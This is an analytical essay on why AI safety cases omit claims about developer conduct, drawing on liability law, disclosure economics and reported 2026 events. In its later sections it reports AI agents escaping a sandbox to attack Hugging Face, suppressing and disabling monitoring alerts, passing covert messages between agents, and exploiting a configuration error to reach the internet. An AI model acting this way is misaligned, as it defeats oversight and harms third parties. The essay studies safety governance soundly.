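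Safety cases can also become formulaic when regulators require them. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher whose warnings Haddon-Cave endorsed, thought organisations should worry when every safety case in an industry starts to look the same, because the writers may be forcing new problems into a structure that a regulator has already accepted. A law requiring an organisational section in AI safety cases could have the same result if every developer copied the first section that a regulator accepted.

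A reviewer's knowledge and authority to refuse a safety case therefore matter as much as the duty to write one. The Nimrod team had an independent adviser that did not read the reports. An AI regulator would need people who can question a company's account of its own decisions, as well as people who can test its models.

### Where the comparison with frontier AI fails

The older regimes rely on a reasonably well-defined setting. An oil platform stands in one place and does one job, and the military manual says an effective argument depends on a clear account of how and where crews will use the aircraft. A general-purpose model has millions of users with different aims, so its developer can't describe every use in advance and relies more on noticing new uses and responding to them. The organisational premise is therefore more important for AI and harder to support.

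The timescales also differ. The Nimrod safety case took four years, for an aircraft that had been in service for more than 30. AI developers replace models within months, so a yearly review could arrive after its model has been replaced. A short history also does little to prevent the "safe anyway" assumption, since a developer can always point out that its previous model caused no disaster.

Cullen wanted safety to be organised by the people a failure would directly affect. Oil workers live on the platform and aircrew fly in the aircraft, but most of the people a frontier model could harm have never met its developer. They can't inspect its safety case, so they can't correct it as a Nimrod engineer could have.

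Separating safety from security also weakens a safety case less in the older industries. Stealing the plans of an oil platform does not give the thief a platform, and the operator's safety case still describes the real one. But someone who copies a model's weights has a working model that the developer's safety case does not cover. Nuclear regulation is a closer comparison, since stolen material can do harm elsewhere, but a nuclear operator can discover a theft by counting what remains, which would not work for copied weights because the originals are still in place.

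## How liability and commercial cost can keep a premise out

Suppose a real developer publicly adopted claim C2.1 from the misuse case, promising to restrict a dangerous model within a month of a warning. If it then took five weeks, a state could sue it for breaking the promise, an injured person could cite the warning as proof that it knew of the danger, and a customer could say it had been misled. According to the incentive explanation, developers leave the claim out because they foresee this liability, or the revenue they would lose by keeping the promise.

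### False and misleading statements

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead about whether they follow their own frameworks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

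The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith from its ban on misleading statements. The exemption doesn't cover failure to comply with a framework, which is a separate violation. A developer that sincerely promised a one-month response in its framework could therefore break the law by taking five weeks.

A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The commenter admits not knowing what works in court, and the good-faith exception addresses much of this concern. According to the California State Assembly, late amendments added the exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

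Investors can sue for much more. The US securities regulation Rule 10b-5 forbids companies to mislead people who buy or sell their shares, either by misstating an important fact or by leaving out a fact whose absence makes another statement misleading. The Securities Act of 1933 is stricter about the document a company files before first selling shares to the public. If that document is materially wrong, investors can usually recover losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

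Investor suits over AI are becoming more common. The Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) cites a count of seven AI-related investor class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. The recurring complaints concern exaggerated claims about the use of AI, hidden costs, infrastructure spending and share promotion. One pension fund sued Apple, alleging that it had promoted a smarter version of Siri before a working version existed. A false claim about weight security could lead to a similar suit, but safety claims are not among the main themes so far, and courts have often been sceptical of AI-related investor suits.

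Courts also distinguish false statements of fact from general corporate optimism. A safety case needs checkable claims, such as "no employee can copy the weights alone", but a cautious lawyer would prefer claims that are hard to prove false, such as "we take security seriously". Liability may therefore lead developers to make vague claims with token evidence more often than to say nothing.

### A written warning as proof of knowledge

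In a negligence suit, the injured person generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. It helps to show that the company could have foreseen the danger. A developer's own safety case could contain that proof, particularly if it lists a defeater and leaves it unanswered. For example, D2.2 in the cyber template concerns developers' incentives against withdrawing a model. It is harmless in a paper by GovAI and AISI, but if a developer's chief executive signed a safety case containing it, lawyers for people harmed by the model could use it against the company.

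No public lawsuit has yet depended on a frontier safety case. Several 2026 suits rely on what a developer knew, though they use consumer and nuisance law. ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI, claiming it's downplaying safety issues* describes a complaint alleging that OpenAI put market dominance ahead of safety despite warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

California's suit of 16 November 2026 is closer to the subject of the sketches, because it concerns the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta supports the case partly with OpenAI's own disclosures (Associated Press,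 *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). In October the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and it later published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has tested the allegations, but a lawyer at another company could already conclude that plaintiffs may cite a frank report on failed monitoring in a complaint.

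Four nonprofits made a broader argument the same month. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) summarises the nonprofits' claim that the companies are knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks. The nonprofits want court orders, and an order restricting how a developer trains its models could cost it far more than a fine.

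### Promises to customers and the public

Consumer law treats a safety claim as part of what a company sells. Texas has sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive trade practices law. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports the state's allegation that the company marketed an inadequately protected product as reliable and safe. Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October 2026. They want penalties and orders to stop misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI says it has improved its safeguards, especially for young people, and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

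These ten suits are mainly about a chatbot's effects on its users, particularly children, so they have little bearing on stolen weights or slow withdrawals. California's suit, however, involves a premise that the sketches also need. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI assured the public its experimental tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state argues that this assurance of containment was deceptive. The debate sketch by Buhl and colleagues assumes a secure test environment without argument. A real developer that published the same assumption as fact could face the same accusation.

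### The exposure that silence creates

Saying nothing is safer in some areas of law than in others. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, though a half-truth can. A developer that says nothing about weight security therefore faces less risk of liability to its shareholders than one that praises its security and leaves out a known break-in. Silence is riskier in a document filed for a share sale, where leaving out a required fact can create liability, and under SB 53, which penalises large developers that fail to publish required documents.

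A developer that discloses little can also appear to be hiding something. Bonta says the public does not know the extent of OpenAI's violations because of the company's "lack of transparency". The complaint, as The Vanguard USA quotes it from another outlet, describes OpenAI's answers to the state's subpoenas as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. The suit therefore uses OpenAI's disclosures against it and also criticises it for disclosing too little.

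A developer that has investigated a danger and dealt with it is usually in a stronger position in court than one that never looked. Its safety case would be part of its defence, much as OpenAI's spokesperson responded to California by listing the company's published reports. A developer is in the worst position if it has a report describing a serious weakness and has done nothing about it. Publishing the report would draw attention to the weakness, but a subpoena could uncover it anyway.

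Securities law sometimes makes companies disclose unflattering facts. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns in its share sale prospectus that state-backed hackers or insiders could get into its systems, that bad actors might seek jobs there under false identities, and that outsiders could put pressure on its employees. Anthropic also says that insurers may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the company admits that models' awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

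Anthropic's three 2024 sketches contain much less about human thieves than its prospectus does. The prospectus is in effect a long list of defeaters (reasons a claim might be false), but it doesn't make the claims they would defeat. A warning to investors has a different purpose from a safety case. It protects Anthropic if theft happens, so the company needs neither to claim that it can prevent theft nor to produce evidence.

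### What legal protections cover

Some rules already protect candour, but none was designed for a safety case:

| Protection | What it covers | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's good-faith exception | Reasonable, honest statements that turn out to be wrong | Breaking a promise in the framework |
| SB 53's confidentiality rules | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks, which the public cannot obtain under the state's public records law | Use of the same reports by the Attorney General |
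| The 1995 US safe harbour for forecasts to investors | Forward-looking statements with meaningful warnings attached | Statements made in a company's first public share sale, and claims about present facts |
| US Federal Rule of Evidence 407 | Fixes made after an accident, which a plaintiff cannot use to prove negligence | Warnings written before the accident |

C2.1 is a statement about the future, so the 1995 safe harbour might cover it when a listed company presents it to investors. The safe harbour would not cover a statement that the company restricted its last three dangerous models on time, even though past response times are better evidence than promises.

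Lawmakers could go further by adopting a rule like the US aviation scheme that lets pilots avoid a penalty for many unintentional violations if they report them promptly. For AI, such a rule could prevent a state from using an honestly reported drill failure against a developer that fixed the problem within a set time. It would need limits, since a developer could otherwise report a danger, leave it in place and claim immunity. If the incentive explanation is right, the rule should lead developers to publish more about their own failures, even without a new way to measure them.

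### Commercial cost and Anthropic's revised policy

Keeping a promise can cost far more than the penalty for breaking it. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic would lose about $5.6 billion from a month without sales. Restricting one model would cost much less, but could still easily cost more than a $1 million fine.

Anthropic published the first version of its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. It matched stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that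 unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition.

Anthropic (2026) gave a longer explanation. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. Governments had also acted slowly, and one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic said it could have made the higher standards easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

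Anthropic's account cites commercial cost, but also uncertain tests, which are a problem of evidence, and slow governments, which leave a gap in mandate. Anthropic also says that the safeguards it had already introduced were feasible at a reasonable cost; the expensive commitments were those it had yet to carry out.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds regular risk reports and a roadmap of public goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The commentator thezvi objects that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on for important decisions. In his view, nothing in the new policy stops a release in advance, and Anthropic no longer has to keep itself able to pause. The company must make a strong argument that its models are safe, but he says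 Anthropic itself decides what counts as a good argument.

Anthropic responds that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. That may well be right, but it makes the organisational premise harder to support, because a reviewer would have to predict what competitors will do before predicting whether Anthropic will hold back. In thezvi's reading, version 3.0 commits Anthropic to putting safety first only while it is in the lead.

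He also asks whether Anthropic called its plans "goals" to avoid violating SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. The timing fits, as SB 53 had taken effect less than two months earlier, and the law penalises large developers for not following their frameworks. Against the suspicion, Anthropic supported the SB 53 bill and says it meets its legal duties partly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. But a separate document could also let a company keep modest promises where the law can enforce them and put ambitious ones elsewhere. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that division, because SB 53's definition of a framework might be broad enough to include both documents.

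Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, with four revisions in less than five months. SB 53 lets a large developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A safety case that cites a policy therefore needs to name the version and explain how a change to the policy would affect the argument.

Anthropic's share sale adds a further difficulty, because a safety reviewer wants evidence that the company would give up revenue after a warning, while investors generally hope it won't. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. According to the Hindustan Times's report on a draft, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" with unclear returns. In November, however, the company accepted some cost by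 delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks.

### What silence reveals about the evidence

Economists have studied when sellers will publish private information. If publishing is free, nobody can lie, and everybody knows that all sellers hold evidence, then all but the worst seller should publish. Readers assume that a silent seller is average among the silent ones, so the best silent seller gains by publishing. This lowers the average for the rest, and the process repeats until only the worst is left. Two groups of papers explain why the process can stop earlier.

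Ronald Dye in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon in 1988, considered sellers who might have no evidence to publish. Let the quality of a developer's evidence be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let p be the probability that it has any. A developer with evidence publishes only if the quality is above some threshold t. At the threshold it gains nothing by publishing, so t must equal the average quality that readers expect from a silent developer:

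t = [(1 − p) × ½ + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

The top of the fraction has two parts. Developers with no evidence have an average quality of ½, since readers know nothing about them, and developers hiding poor evidence average t/2. The bottom is the total probability of silence. Solving for t gives:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

If half of all developers hold evidence (p = 0.5), t is 0.41 and 71% of silent developers have no evidence. If 90% hold evidence, t falls to 0.24 and only 32% of silent developers have none. The other 68% are withholding evidence that would make them look worse than silence does.

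Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 modelled sellers who all hold evidence but must pay to publish it. The payment could stand for a developer's legal exposure or for trade secrets that a competitor might copy. If the value of developers' evidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and publishing costs c, a developer at the threshold value t gets t − c by publishing and t/2 by staying silent. Setting these equal gives t = 2c, so developers with evidence below 2c stay silent as long as c is less than 0.5. With a cost of 0.2, 40% of developers publish nothing even though they all have evidence.

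A reader can't tell from silence alone whether a developer has no evidence or bad evidence. Suppose that half of all developers are silent. This would happen if publishing were free and 75% of developers had evidence, in which case half of the silent developers would have none. It would also happen if all developers had evidence and publishing cost 0.25, in which case every silent developer would be withholding evidence.

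An outside estimate of p helps readers interpret a developer's silence. Few developers can have good evidence that they would withdraw a profitable model, so p is low for C2.1 and silence about it is weak grounds for suspicion. Developers can easily buy access audits and penetration tests, so p should be much higher for security claims and silence about them is more worrying. Compulsory audits, such as those Illinois will require from 2028, raise p, while a safe harbour lowers c. Either should make silence less common, but compulsory audits also make any remaining silence more suspicious.

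Developers can also choose p. If publication is free and readers know p, a developer's expected rating in the model is 0.5 whatever p is, because the gains from good results and the losses from bad ones cancel out. A developer that cares only about its reputation therefore gains nothing on average by investigating itself, and even a small legal risk from holding a bad result would give it a reason not to. Evidence would then be missing because of an incentive, and the tractability and incentive explanations would both be partly true.

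The model assumes that published evidence is truthful and that readers can judge its quality. The second assumption does not hold for token evidence. If readers mistake an emergency protocol for proof that a company would use it, a developer with poor evidence can get a better rating by publishing the protocol than by publishing nothing.

### Imaginary companies and authors with nothing to sell

Liability is a poor explanation for what the six published sketches omit, because they describe imaginary companies, which cannot mislead shareholders or break promises to customers. All six also appeared before SB 53 became law in September 2025, although older consumer and securities laws already applied to claims made by real companies.

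Anthropic's sketches show how easily an author can avoid legal exposure. Their disclaimer left the company free to discuss its conduct frankly, and the imaginary developer promises to withdraw a dangerous model and tell the public, a promise that a cautious lawyer would delete first. Testing that promise with an invented drill or record of response times would have created no more liability than the promise itself.

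A developer's staff might still worry that a sketch would set a standard for their employer. If Anthropic had published a sketch that relied on regular shutdown drills, a regulator could later ask for the results of its actual drills. This concern is plausible, but it would also apply to the promises in the sketches, and Anthropic published those.

The four sketches by authors with no model to sell are a more serious problem for the incentive explanation, because they also leave claims about the developer's conduct unsupported.

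### Dependence on developers

A defender of the incentive explanation can reply that institutes and nonprofits have their own interests. They need developers' permission to test models or examine records, and their researchers may hope for a grant or a job from a developer. Writing a paper about executives who ignore warnings might not help those researchers get the grant or the job.

Outside evaluators' access depends heavily on developers' goodwill, because a company that grants access voluntarily can usually withdraw it. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records about the Hugging Face attack, and that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September to expand outside evaluators' access.

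People also move between the groups. Mikita Balesni worked at Apollo Research when he led the scheming report, and Tomek Korbak worked at AISI when he co-wrote that report and the cyber template. Both later joined OpenAI. The prospect of a job at a developer could have influenced what they wrote, but they may equally have moved because OpenAI had the models they wanted to study.

The content of the sketches fits the reply less well. Authors afraid of offending developers would have been safer omitting D2.2, though leaving it undeveloped could reflect caution.

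Feakins et al. and Lee et al., who seem to depend less on developers, also left the developer's conduct out of their examples. Dependence may have made some authors more cautious, but it can't be the main cause of the omission if authors with little at stake left out much the same thing.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had co-written some of the six sketches, but Wang had not. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

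The researchers believe OpenAI punished them for their safety work. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He thinks the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property, and the researchers' joint letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

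OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reports the company's claim that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and remained committed to outside evaluation.

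The public record does not show who is right. A company might refuse to give details whether it had caught employees leaking secrets or wanted to silence them. All three had recently voiced alarm in public about AI risk. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI had evidently tolerated some open criticism, though it may later have stopped.

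Even if the researchers' account is entirely correct, the dismissals are very weak evidence about the sketches. They happened nearly two years after Balesni and Korbak's 2024 papers, neither man worked for the company when he wrote them, and the dispute was about contact with outside evaluators. The dismissals could matter more for future safety cases than for explaining past ones, because evidence for an organisational claim often has to come from employees, and the three researchers fear that their former colleagues will now be less willing to speak.

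SB 53 gives those colleagues only partial protection. It forbids retaliation against staff responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents if they have good reason to report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the Attorney General, federal authorities, their superiors or colleagues with authority to investigate. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who gives them evidence about the company's conduct must rely on the company's permission or other laws.

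## What developers' real risk reports include

Developers' reports on real models are a better test of the three explanations than the sketches are, because a developer can draw on its own records and a court could hold the company to what it writes.

### Anthropic's report of August 2026

Anthropic began writing such reports voluntarily. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that might later arise under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 of that policy introduced a risk report every three to six months, as thezvi explains. The second, published on 14 August 2026, covers February to July in 186 pages. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research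 at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. Claims 1 to 4 are about the models, including that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claims 5 and 6 are that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from a misaligned model. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered the threats well enough, and Claim 8 is that there is little risk of somebody making a model misaligned on purpose.

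The eight main claims do not include the premise that Anthropic's staff will act on a warning. Claims 5 and 6 depend on it, because some of the monitoring happens after the model has acted and can prevent further harm only if somebody responds. This premise is assumed in the main claims, as it was in Anthropic's sketches.

The first four claims take up about 26 pages. The part closest to an organisational claim is the review that a model goes through before Anthropic's staff can use it, which takes up about one page. The misalignment section covers weight security in less than a page, in an appendix on controls that block harmful actions. A review of the assessment by Claude, the model family being assessed, takes up about two pages. Page counts are a crude measure, and Anthropic can't reasonably publish a plan of its network. But the four limitations it lists for the argument are also all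 about models, such as the possibility that they may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Anthropic is more open about its past conduct. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists several failures that the company disclosed, including a case in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions, and the eleven-month gap in its filters on dangerous requests. Such disclosures are the kind of evidence that an organisational claim needs, although here they count against the claim. C2.1 in the misuse case gives a developer one month from when it sees the risk rising, but Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap in its filters.

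These disclosures fit poorly with a simple version of the incentive explanation. A company that cared only about legal exposure would probably have left out that agents ran unmonitored, or at least described it more vaguely. Anthropic may have expected the facts to come out anyway, but it still put them in a document that a plaintiff could quote.

### What METR accepted and what it doubted

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the misalignment argument on behalf of METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions after hearing its comments.

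Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

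The internal version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so anyone who read only the public version would probably trust the monitoring too much. Withholding such examples is reasonable because they could show a model or an attacker what the monitors miss. It is still uncomfortable that the withheld evidence was unfavourable, but Anthropic did let METR publish that fact, which warns outsiders without revealing the details.

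A developer can doubt its monitoring and still be right to call the risk low, as an invented calculation shows. Suppose that a catastrophe needs a model that is capable enough (1%), has harmful aims (10%) and escapes the monitoring (20%). If these are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 0.02%. Monitoring that is three times as likely to fail raises it only to 0.06%. But if the model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk is 1% with the original monitoring and 3% with the weaker monitoring. In practice the gap could widen further, because a more capable model is probably also better at evading monitors.

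On METR's reading, much of Anthropic's case becomes an inability argument, the kind that depends least on the developer's conduct. The missing organisational premise therefore matters less for the models of July 2026 than for their successors.

In May, METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence. The February risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models, and METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion that automated research posed very little risk, but largely because of later evidence, including its own tests.

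METR had much deeper access for the August report, including extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is the clock problem from C2.1, in which a developer that is slow to recognise a threshold can act late without breaking a promise. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research since the previous report.

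Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks much of this checking is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that developers' claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine its overseers. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so other scientists can judge both the company and the investigators.

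Cotra's diagnosis supports the tractability explanation for claims about models, but supports it less well for claims about companies' conduct. This is because some of the evidence she wants is about how companies manage the risk now, and they already have much of that evidence.

### OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face incident

During 2026, OpenAI began testing an assumption it had made about containment. In July it was measuring the hacking abilities of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. It had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do, and relied on a sandbox to contain them. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A heading in OpenAI's technical report still describes such tests as conducted "in a secure environment".

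| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents use an internal tool in unexpected ways to communicate with one another |
| Early July | Agents compromise the same tool and cause an outage |
| July | Agents leave the test environment and break into Hugging Face |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces tighter restrictions and a pause in its largest planned reinforcement learning run |
| 20 September | A model in training uses a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI halts training of its most capable models |
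| 28 September | OpenAI publishes its guidelines for safety cases |
| 1 October | Training resumes without live internet access |
| 23 October | OpenAI reports on its attacks on its own containment and makes such attacks part of its safety cases |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes an account of how it manages risk from training to deployment |

The events in the first two rows were warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a message board that the agents used, which reappeared after a wipe. If anyone at OpenAI noticed the messages in May and understood them, a one-month deadline like the one in C2.1 would have expired before the break-in. With a safety case that made an explicit claim about containment, staff could have recorded the messages as a defeater of that claim.

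New methods explain some of the change, since OpenAI had no comparably capable agents to use as testers when the sketches appeared. But OpenAI already had the models that escaped in July, so it could have told them to try to escape beforehand. OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails on its public products, which it had not applied to these tests, would have detected the incident as unsafe.

Legal pressure does not fit the timing well as an explanation. California sued after OpenAI had rebuilt its containment, and the White House accord came nine days after the September halt. OpenAI could have feared a lawsuit from July onwards, but California's AI law only required it to describe how it handled risks from internal use. Outside pressure better explains a later step. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce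 and Goodfire deep access to its models and systems, and that the company links this to its commitments under the accord.

Each tightening of controls followed a disruptive incident. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic as saying that it hardened its test environments "in response to our own incidents" and temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access.

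This looks like an effect of incentives, since leaving containment untested had become worse for OpenAI than testing it. But OpenAI also learned from the incidents that its sandbox was weaker than it had thought, and a company indifferent to those incentives would have responded to that too. One way to distinguish the two explanations would be to see whether OpenAI is as vigorous in testing premises that have not yet failed publicly, such as the claim that no human thief could steal the weights.

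OpenAI's own policy may also have contributed to the August pause. Its voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, requires adequate safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, even if the company does not plan to release it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports both the pause and OpenAI's rewriting of its safety rules. The pause could therefore be evidence that OpenAI kept its commitment, but the evidence is weaker because the company was changing that commitment at the same time.

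### What the new evidence supports

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has built a control that stops further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a command. The control works at the level of the computing infrastructure, so it does not depend on each research team having its own off switch. It is far better evidence than an emergency protocol that OpenAI is able to stop a model, but it does not show that someone would give the command.

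The September halt, which lasted 11 days and covered both training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, is evidence that somebody will halt work. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI later cited the competitive harm from this decision as a reason for common standards. Because the halt evidently put the company at a disadvantage, it is a much better test of willingness than a drill. Still, by the formula used earlier for response times, two prompt decisions in a row are compatible with a developer that is late up to 78% of the time, and it is debatable whether the August pause was prompt.

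Decisions to resume are harder to assess. OpenAI says it will keep its training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI has not said what those safeguards would look like. In its September guidelines, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement is strong if somebody can reject the documents, but for now OpenAI itself decides whether they are good enough.

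| Premise | Anthropic's report, August 2026 | OpenAI's documents, August to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer acts on warnings | Assumed in the main claims; past lapses disclosed | Partly supported: two pauses and a timed stop control |
| Nobody steals the weights | Stated in less than a page of the misalignment section | No section of its own in the November account |
| Test environments contain the model | Stated briefly among the blocking controls | Supported by repeated tests, though outside testers had not verified the fixes |

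David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn and said that companies were not being nearly careful enough. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argues that people need to look past specific rules and new laws and talk about culture, which is an organisational premise. He is one person describing an employer he had just left, but few people were better placed to know what the published reports left out.

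### Voluntary frameworks and legal ones

Developers now often publish two frameworks, one voluntary and one required by law. Andrew Maynard, who studies risk, compared both kinds at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*. He thinks companies tend to keep a risk in their voluntary frameworks if it is measurable, severe and auditable, and if keeping it doesn't hurt their competitive position too much.

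Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked the risk that models would change people's beliefs on the same kind of scale it used for hacking or biological weapons. The April 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* confirms this and says the company would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In May 2026, persuasion returned as "harmful manipulation" in the framework OpenAI wrote for California's law and the EU's code of practice. Maynard found little evidence that the risk had suddenly grown in between.

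This is some of the clearest support for the mandate explanation, because OpenAI left manipulation out when it chose the list of subjects and included it when regulators chose the list. The tractability explanation fits this case poorly, since OpenAI wrote the section once it had to, even though it admits that its approach to manipulation is exploratory and less developed than its other work.

Persuasion is a type of risk, though, and premises about the developer may follow a different pattern. Maynard's filters, which combine the tractability and incentive explanations, suggest why. A claim that a company will withdraw a profitable product does badly on both counts, because it is hard to measure and audit, and costly to keep. A claim about weight security is easier to measure and audit, but meeting a high standard is expensive.

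The legal framework is also narrower in places. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. The Hugging Face incident happened two months later, in an internal test of an unreleased model. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

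Those practices leave the company's leaders considerable freedom. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. A safety case that relied on the group would need evidence about how often the leaders overrule it, and why.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, saying that its legal framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility both there and in its revised scaling policy. Amodei also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money. One was to delay the general release of its Mythos-class models, which it had in February, until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks this gave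 up much of a several-month lead.

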